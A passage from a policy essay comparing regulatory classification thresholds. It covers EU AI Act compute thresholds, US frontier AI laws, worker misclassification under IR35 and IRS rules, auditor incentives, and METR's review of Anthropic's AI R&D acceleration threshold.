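| Its market value came mostly from China, and its EU turnover was low | The value and the number of EU users showed its financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users |
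| Many users also used other networks, and TikTok was smaller than Facebook or Instagram | TikTok had quickly reached half their size, and its users were highly engaged |
| It was a challenger, and rivals had copied its features | It had been one in 2018, but had since strengthened its position despite the copies |

None of these arguments was silly, and a neutral judge who weighed them from scratch might have found the case close. But the company had to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and a close case does not meet that standard. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that they did not change the result.

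ByteDance appealed. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, it contends that its arguments should at least have led the Commission to open a market investigation. At the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, and the Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). Foo expected a ruling within months.

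Companies sometimes contest designation successfully. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways even though they met the thresholds. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Facebook and Messenger, as De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* reports.

If Annex III worked in this way, the CV-ranking company would have to meet the high-risk requirements until it convinced an authority that an exception applied, so it would gain nothing from a weak declaration. But the Commission has designated only a handful of gatekeepers, all with large legal departments. An authority that had to rule on every exemption under Annex III might face thousands of small companies, some with harmless products and no income until the authority replied. The Commission's task was also easier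 because ByteDance did not dispute that it met the numerical thresholds, while a software company can dispute what its product is for.

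## Numerical thresholds for models and companies

The AI Act has a numerical presumption of its own, which applies to general-purpose models, not to systems like the CV-ranking tool. It depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Such a model counts as posing a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

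The amendments of July 2026 did not change that figure. Fines became possible a few days later, on 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Notifying, objecting and designating

The developer still classifies its own model first, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will, which can be before training starts. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway.

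A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a standard that ByteDance failed to meet when it contested its designation as a gatekeeper. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission still regards a risky model as risky when it has good safeguards.

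Developers should find it easier over time to argue that a model trained with a given amount of computing power is not "high impact", because the term means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and those keep improving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of that, so its developer could plausibly say that it is far from the frontier.

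The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its criteria include the model's size and training data, and it has indicated that autonomy or the ability to use tools can be decisive. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore still be designated, but it gains time because its duties begin only when the Commission notifies it. A developer that crosses the threshold without telling the Commission has those duties from the moment it crosses.

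### Two lines in the American laws

California and New York set the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law, SB 53, covers a model only if it is also general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

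Both laws also set a second threshold, which applies to the company. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

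The first version of New York's law instead measured developers by their computing, combining 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training and sells nothing would have owed the full set of duties under the old test, but owes only the basic ones under the new test.

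Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also singles out large frontier developers, who will eventually need independent audits.

### Estimating training compute

For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the words and parts of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

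A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the European line. With 24 trillion tokens the result is 1.008 × 10^25, just above it. Dropping one trillion of those tokens, about 4% of the data, brings the model back under at 9.66 × 10^24, and probably makes little difference to what it can do.

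This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

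Developers can also estimate a model's training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days if they run at 50% of their peak. If the developer assumes 40% instead, the estimate for the same run falls to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

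The European Commission accepts either method as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A reported 9.9 × 10^24 could therefore be within the margin even if the true figure was almost 1.29 × 10^25. A developer may be tempted to choose the most convenient number in that range, but the estimate must reflect its best judgement and it must document its assumptions.

### What goes into the total

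Deciding which computation to count is harder. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines make some large exceptions.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces) | Yes, including anything the developer throws away |
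| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Answering users' questions | No, because this isn't training |

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a parent model, another 10^24 generating private training data with it, and 3 × 10^24 training a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a parent far above the threshold.

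The guidelines may partly close this gap, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. They mention distillation as a reason why it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they don't clearly settle whether a distilled model gets the same classification as the model it was distilled from. New York's original bill explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended text drops that provision and counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

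Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computation a model does in use. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can get better answers by letting a model compute for longer, without adding to its training total. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores, but it did not try this with OpenAI's o1 because extra computation in use could distort the relationship between test scores and training compute.

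### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission says few modifications are this large now.

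This rule leaves a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, less than one-third, so by this measure it is not the provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still look at how much the model's capabilities had changed. However, neither company would have a clear duty to report the model, so the Commission would first have to find it.

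New York's definition protects small modifiers differently. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so a start-up that lightly adapts a very large model doesn't qualify.

### How firms behave near a line

The best-known evidence on how firms respond to numerical thresholds comes from French labour law. Once a firm had 50 employees, it had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. It found that firms clustered just below 50 employees and that their number dropped sharply at 50, a pattern economists call bunching.

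The researchers estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages had been free to fall. These estimates depend on the researchers' model of how firms grow and wages adjust, so they are much less certain than the pile-up, which is visible in a simple count of firms.

Some of those firms may have been small only on paper. In a 2010 study of the same thresholds, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found that the bunching was much weaker in payroll declarations than in tax records. A firm can stay below a threshold by hiring fewer people or by counting them differently, and a single set of records may not show which it did. AI developers can likewise stay below a compute threshold by training on less data or by assuming a favorably low utilization rate for their chips.

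Nobody seems to have measured whether AI models bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list contained 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Six had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, which would be surprising if developers were carefully avoiding the threshold. But several of those models came out before the AI Act became law, and the list omits models just below the threshold, which a test for bunching would need.

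The estimates are also too rough to test for bunching, which would require distinguishing 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.05 × 10^25. When Epoch AI checked its test-score method against models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the Meta Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24, which put it on the wrong side of the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that were probably below the threshold, but it could not rule out that they were above it.

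The Commission's notifications won't fill this gap, because developers below the threshold don't have to send one. French researchers, by contrast, could count firms on both sides of the threshold they studied. If bunching does appear in AI, it will probably be among second-tier developers, since a company can't compete at the frontier with models below 10^25 FLOP. A company planning a model of about that size anyway would give up little by trimming its training data by a few per cent.

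### Easy to check, but a moving target

The strongest argument for a numerical threshold is that it leaves less room for interpretation than the test for the CV-ranking tool, whose maker can argue for years about whether ranking is "preparatory". To claim 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 would have to misstate how many chips it used and for how long, and an authority could compare that claim with electricity bills and cloud invoices. But the check is easy only for someone with the power to demand those records. Epoch AI has looked harder than almost anyone, and it still can't tell whether 22 models are above or below the threshold.

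Compute is a poor guide to what a model is for. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, along with whether it can generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called this criterion fairly straightforward, but the guidelines let judgement override it in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can be if its abilities are unusually broad.

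Yew and colleagues cite research that calls compute thresholds a gameable proxy. Distillation and inference-time computation support that view, but a fixed threshold also becomes a poorer measure of risk when nobody is gaming it, because more developers exceed it as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

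Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. Abilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026, and a new model with those abilities would fall below the threshold. If the abilities were dangerous in 2024, they would presumably still be dangerous in 2026, unless defences had improved.

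Raising the threshold would therefore exempt models that are no longer advanced, but it would also exempt more models with the capabilities that first worried legislators. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary and lets it add other indicators, such as test results. These would track ability more closely than compute does, but they would leave more room for argument than a compute threshold, because a developer can influence how well its model does on a test.

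### Thresholds for the company

Some scholars would rather regulate the developer than the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules for the large companies that build the most advanced AI, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates as a whole, including how well it protects its models and how it uses them internally before release.

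A company threshold handles distillation well. If the threshold were $1 billion a year in research spending, a developer above it would have the same duties for a large model and for a smaller one distilled from it, and nobody would need to decide which training run produced what. It would also be easier to audit, since companies already keep accounts. But it could miss a small company with a dangerous model, which might fall below every existing spending and revenue threshold if it had built the model cheaply on top of someone else's.

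Companies can game company thresholds too. The French rule, which was a company threshold, produced the clearest bunching on record. New York's inclusion of affiliates should stop a large company from moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales, but an investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it is not an affiliate. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 won't count as large until 2028. In a fast-growing industry, it could release several models before then.

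American rules combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which makes the increase in duties at the revenue threshold less abrupt. A developer with $499 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations already has to publish basic information and report incidents. Another $2 million in sales would add to those duties rather than create all of them at once, so the developer has less reason to stay below $500 million than it would if smaller companies had no duties.

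## Who decides: the firm, its customer, an assessor or the state

Applying a revenue threshold takes little judgement, but most tests in employment and AI law require a lot, and the firm with money at stake usually makes the first judgement. In 2017 the British government transferred that responsibility from one group of firms to their customers.

### When the customer decides

Many British contractors work through a company of their own, often because they pay less tax that way. Since 2000, the off-payroll working rules, known as IR35, have taxed these contractors like employees if they would have been employees had their clients hired them directly. At first, the contractor's own company decided whether the rules applied. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, estimated that only about one in ten of the companies that should have applied the rules did so.

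The decision moved to the client in April 2017 for public bodies and in April 2021 for medium-sized and large private businesses. HMRC estimated that the public sector change raised about £550 million in extra income tax and National Insurance (the British social security contribution) in the first 12 months. That figure does not subtract the fall in tax paid through contractors' companies when contractors are taxed as employees. Still, a rule that most companies had ignored began to bring in money, although the test for employment had not changed.

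This is partly because liability moved along with the decision. Suppose a bank pays a contractor's company £60,000 a year and wrongly treats her as outside the rules. Full income tax and National Insurance on that sum come to about £23,000 at 2025–26 rates, and HMRC can demand it from the bank. Until April 2024 the bank owed all of it, even if the contractor and her company had already paid other taxes on the same money. If the bank wrongly treats her as inside the rules, she bears most of the loss. The bank pays the employer's share of National Insurance, but it may recover that by offering a lower rate.

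Some clients responded by refusing to assess individual cases. In 2017 the body overseeing English hospitals told hospitals to treat all temporary staff as inside the rules, then withdrew the instruction after a legal challenge. Before the rules changed for the private sector, several large banks announced that they would stop using contractors who worked through their own companies. Nobody has a reliable count of how many genuine contractors were placed inside the rules. IR35 taxes those workers like employees but doesn't entitle them to holiday or sick pay from the client. A House of Lords committee warned in 2020 that the reform was creating "zero-rights employees".

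Clients also made the opposite mistake. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in 2022 that government departments and agencies had spent or expected to spend £263 million on tax for workers they had wrongly treated as self-employed. These public bodies had no obvious motive to evade tax, so at least some of the errors came from the test itself.

HMRC had tried to make the test easier with a free online questionnaire, Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST). HMRC promises to stand by the result if the user's answers are accurate. About one in five uses of the version released in November 2019 ended without a decision on status, according to HMRC's published figures. Critics also say that CEST often gives the wrong result because it assumes that both sides have obligations to each other, which is one condition of employment, instead of asking about it.

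The web tool that Schnitzer and colleagues built for the AI Act works in much the same way, but its mostly yes-or-no questions lead every user to a category. A user who doesn't know whether her system is a "safety component" still has to pick an answer, so the category may only hide her uncertainty, even though it looks more helpful than "unable to determine". Schnitzer and colleagues also mention two public tools of this kind and found no systematic study of how well either works.

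If AI law copied IR35, the supermarket chain would decide whether the CV-ranking tool was high-risk. It knows how its recruiters use the rankings, which the software company may not. But today the chain would have good reason to agree that the tool is not high-risk, because that would spare it a deployer's duties. British clients became cautious because they could owe the tax if they classified a worker wrongly. The supermarket would need a comparable liability before its judgment was more reliable than the provider's, and it might then refuse to buy any hiring software, even harmless tools.

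### When a tax office rules on request

In the United States, a driver who doubts her classification can file Form SS-8 to ask the IRS for a ruling, at no charge. The IRS sends the company the same questionnaire, compares the two accounts and issues a determination that binds the agency as long as the facts stay the same. The IRS will not rule on a hypothetical arrangement, so a company cannot use the form to test a contract before hiring anyone.

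Most requests to the IRS come from workers, and most rulings favor them. This is weak evidence of how common misclassification is, because a worker who is content with her label has no reason to file. The IRS also receives only thousands of requests a year, in a country with millions of contractors. Filing is free but takes some courage, since the company learns who has complained.

A driver can benefit before the ruling. Once she has filed for it, she can attach Form 8919 to her tax return and pay only an employee's share of Social Security and Medicare tax. On $50,000, that is $3,825 instead of about $7,065. If the IRS later decides that she was a contractor, she may owe the difference.

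A ruling against a company does not by itself collect any tax. *Employers Do Not Always Follow Internal Revenue Service Worker Determination Rulings*, a 2013 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined what companies did after such rulings. A company that wants to leave the question unresolved has even less reason to request a ruling, because it could hardly claim an honest mistake after an unfavourable one.

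### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea has built a similar procedure into its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act puts duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, lending and recruitment. A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. The ministry can consult an expert panel. Under the implementing decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend that once.

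For a provider acting in good faith, this is an improvement on Article 6 of the AI Act, under which it cannot get a binding answer before the first sale. A start-up with a CV-ranking tool could describe how recruiters use the scores and have an answer within a couple of months. Thirty days is also much quicker than the IRS's six months or more, but the ministry has not yet had to handle many requests, and the Act is too new to judge by its record.

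The weakness of South Korea's confirmation procedure is that only businesses that develop or supply AI can use it. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot request confirmation, whereas workers file most SS-8 requests. The procedure is also voluntary, so a company that expects the answer "high-impact" can rely on its own assessment instead. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Based on the break-even probabilities, a provider with large compliance costs would have little reason to fear a wrong guess.

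The EU came close to a compulsory version. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted any provider that considered its listed system harmless to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act replaced this with the exemption declaration, which an authority may check later. (For general-purpose models, the European Commission can also designate a model itself.) Under the Parliament's version, an official would have seen every claimed exemption. But this would have required enough officials to review them, and if an overworked office had let the three months pass without objecting, a bad claim might have gained more credibility than it deserved.

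### When an outside assessor checks

Another option is to hire an independent assessor. The AI Act uses "notified bodies", private or public organisations that a government has approved to check products against EU law. Their role is narrower than people often assume.

| High-risk system | Who checks it against the requirements |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The outside body under the product law |
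| Biometric systems, where the provider has not fully applied official standards or none exist | A notified body |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied them | The provider, or a notified body if it prefers |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including recruitment | The provider |

The CV-ranking company therefore assesses its own tool even if it admits that the tool is high-risk. The biometric company goes to a notified body only after it has accepted that its system is on the list. In both cases the assessor checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements, and a company that has wrongly decided its system is not high-risk never has it assessed.

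Medical device law has had this problem for decades. Manufacturers mostly certify their own lowest-risk devices, so a manufacturer can avoid review by a notified body if it puts its device in the bottom class. But the classification rules for devices are detailed and familiar. Schnitzer and colleagues think the AI Act leaves more room for interpretation than these rules do, because it covers a fast-changing technology and there is little earlier practice to draw on.

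Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The auditors will presumably see things that no outsider sees now, but a developer that wrongly believes it is too small for the category won't hire one.

In most such schemes the company chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates,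 but when the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat visits. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a ranking tool's influence on recruiters. Even so, the auditors in both groups had similar training and equipment, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the difference.

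### Anthropic's own threshold

Some AI developers have written their own thresholds, and no law dictates the exact wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 it declared that it had met this threshold. It thereby placed itself in the category with heavier obligations, the reverse of what a delivery company does when it classifies its drivers as contractors.

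*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Making each researcher twice as productive is not enough, since a researcher who sets up experiments in half the time may still have to wait for the same training run.

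In August the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that figure but did not show how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

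### What METR saw

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR also saw forecasts of a future model's results and analyses of how much AI sped up the work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

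Brinsa writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

METR's main finding, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined benchmark score, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. With ranges this wide, a precise threshold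 of two is much less decisive than it seems, because whether a developer has reached it depends on choices the evaluator has to make before calculating the pace.

Readers can't check most of those choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason if the worry is that AI development is already going too fast, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same. METR kept the right to state that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

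### What the declaration rested on

On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner argues that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

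A company has good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmarks measure research that has already happened and waiting for them may mean acting too late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had recognised a past significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are hard for anyone else to verify, and the filing does not specify the future models, the expected acceleration or a date. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from describing, among other things, forecasts for future models. Some outsiders reached a similar conclusion without those forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged on 6 November that the threshold already looked crossed. She works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

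The declaration is limited evidence that developers will classify themselves honestly when doing so is against their interests, because Anthropic wrote both the threshold and the consequences of meeting it. Its plans include recording critical development activity, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and doing more ambitious security research. The policy lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A company selling shares also has a reason to be frank that the software company with the CV tool lacks, because investors can sue if it leaves out a risk it knew about.

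Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessor METR takes no payment for its work. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

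So far the fear of losing access has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later. In November METR wrote that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. But one company's tolerance is a fragile basis for a system of evaluation, since Anthropic can end the arrangement and a less confident company need never start one.

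The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluator. That would not solve the problem of secrecy, but an official can read a trade secret without publishing it. Mowshowitz, who credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

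## How false classifications are found

METR could examine Anthropic's classification because Anthropic gave it access. A firm that has quietly chosen a category with lighter obligations seldom invites outside scrutiny, so an authority first has to work out where to look. American tax and labour officials have decades of experience doing this for misclassified workers, while AI authorities have only a few years of public registers and inventories.

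### What audits of employers found

The broadest American estimate is for 1984. The IRS estimated that 756,000 of 5.15 million employers, or 15%, misclassified 3.4 million employees as contractors that year, according to *Tax Administration* (Gandhi 1996), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the GAO. The 15% is a share of employers, not workers, and includes any employer that misclassified even one person. On average, these employers misclassified four or five people each. *Tax Gap* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service, still described this as the IRS's last comprehensive estimate.

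Many later figures come from state agencies, which audit payrolls to collect unemployment insurance tax. The well-known range of 10% to 30% comes from a 2000 study for the Department of Labor that covered audited firms in nine states. *Billions in Revenue Lost Due to Misclassification and Payroll Fraud* (2010), a fact sheet from the campaign group Jobs with Justice, gives 30% for Michigan, but that figure includes employers that under-report their payroll without misclassifying anyone, such as a restaurant that pays its waiters partly in cash.

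These rates depend heavily on how the auditors pick firms. Suppose a state has 1,000 courier firms, of which 100 misclassify their drivers. If the agency audits 50 firms at random, it should find about five offenders, or 10%. If it audits 50 firms that drivers have complained about, it might find 45, or 90%. The agency can estimate how common misclassification is only from the random audits, but it should not rely on them alone if it wants to recover money.

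### Matching records that already exist

In 1989 the GAO tested a method between these two. American firms send Form 1099 to both the contractor and the IRS to report what they paid. The GAO reasoned that a "contractor" who gets all her income from one firm is more likely to be an employee. By matching the forms with workers' tax returns for 1986, it found 190,809 people who had each earned more than $10,000, all from a single employer. They worked for 32,032 employers in total. GAO's *Information Returns Can Be Used to Identify Employers Who Misclassify Workers* (1989) reports the results of IRS interviews with a random sample of 408 of those employers.

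The officers found signs of misclassification at 157 employers, or 38%. According to GAO, by March 1989 they had fully examined 96 of the 157 and confirmed the problem at 92, which together had misclassified 17,347 workers. The rate among employers selected by matching two sets of records that the IRS already held was more than double the 15% rate among employers in general, though the years and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

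| Rate | What it is a rate of | How officials chose the employers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | US employers that misclassified anyone in 1984 | Estimate for all employers |
| 10% to 30% | Audited firms in nine states that misclassified anyone | State audits, often of firms already under suspicion |
| 38% | Interviewed employers that showed signs of misclassification | Random sample of firms with matching records |
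| 96% | Full examinations that confirmed misclassification | Firms whose interviews had shown signs of it |
| About 90% | IRS collection division examinations in 1988 that led to proposed tax bills | Mostly tips and referrals |

Full examinations that began with tips were about as productive as those that began with matching. The tips came from workers who complained, other agencies and the IRS's own income tax examinations. (Wood LLP's *Ten Things GAO Has to Say About Employee Contractor Misclassification* reports that 71% of closed IRS examinations in a later period led to assessments.) But tips lead only to firms that somebody reports. The collection division made 1,120 examinations in 1988, while the GAO's sample implied that about 12,300 of the 32,032 matched employers had misclassified workers.

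Record matching looks for contractors with only one client. It therefore misses a misclassified driver who also works Saturdays for someone else, and it flags a genuine consultant who has one client that year. A match gives an inspector a reason to call, but the inspector still has to apply the multi-factor test.

Detection also depends on the firm filing the form that reports a worker's pay to the tax office. In 1984 employers filed it for 84% of the workers they had misclassified, and those workers declared 77% of the pay on their own tax returns. Where the employer filed nothing, workers declared only 29%, the Congressional Research Service reports. Some of that gap may reflect differences between firms that file and firms that don't, but the tax office clearly has an easier job when someone other than the taxpayer reports the income.

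The Section 530 safe harbour gives firms that misclassify workers one good reason to file information returns, since it protects only firms that have filed them. The returns help the government detect misclassification, and the firm is protected if the IRS does detect it. This protection is expensive for the government. In the GAO's sample, 25 of the 92 confirmed offenders qualified for it, and the IRS could not assess about $6.7 million of the $16.7 million in taxes and penalties that its officers had recommended. Most of the 25 qualified because an earlier audit, in one case from 1962, had not successfully challenged their classification. Wherever the GAO could identify the type of audit, it was an income tax audit, which usually didn't examine classification.

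Unemployment claims provide another kind of record. When a laid-off driver applies for benefits, the state agency looks for the wages her company reported, finds none and has to ask why. She has less to fear because she has already lost the job, but by then the company may have misclassified her for years.

All of these methods need inspectors. The IRS's examination division made about 109,000 employment tax examinations in 1979, covering 0.43% of the returns filed, but only about 24,000, or 0.09%, in 1988. Its officials blamed the drop on Section 530, which had made the examinations less worthwhile. A separate IRS programme completed 12,983 audits between 1988 and 1995 and recommended reclassifying 527,000 workers, or about 41 per audit, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. Even if each audit had caught a different offender, the programme would have reached less than 2% of the 756,000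 employers in the 1984 estimate. If the penalty only equals the saving, half of offenders must be caught for it to deter misclassification.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

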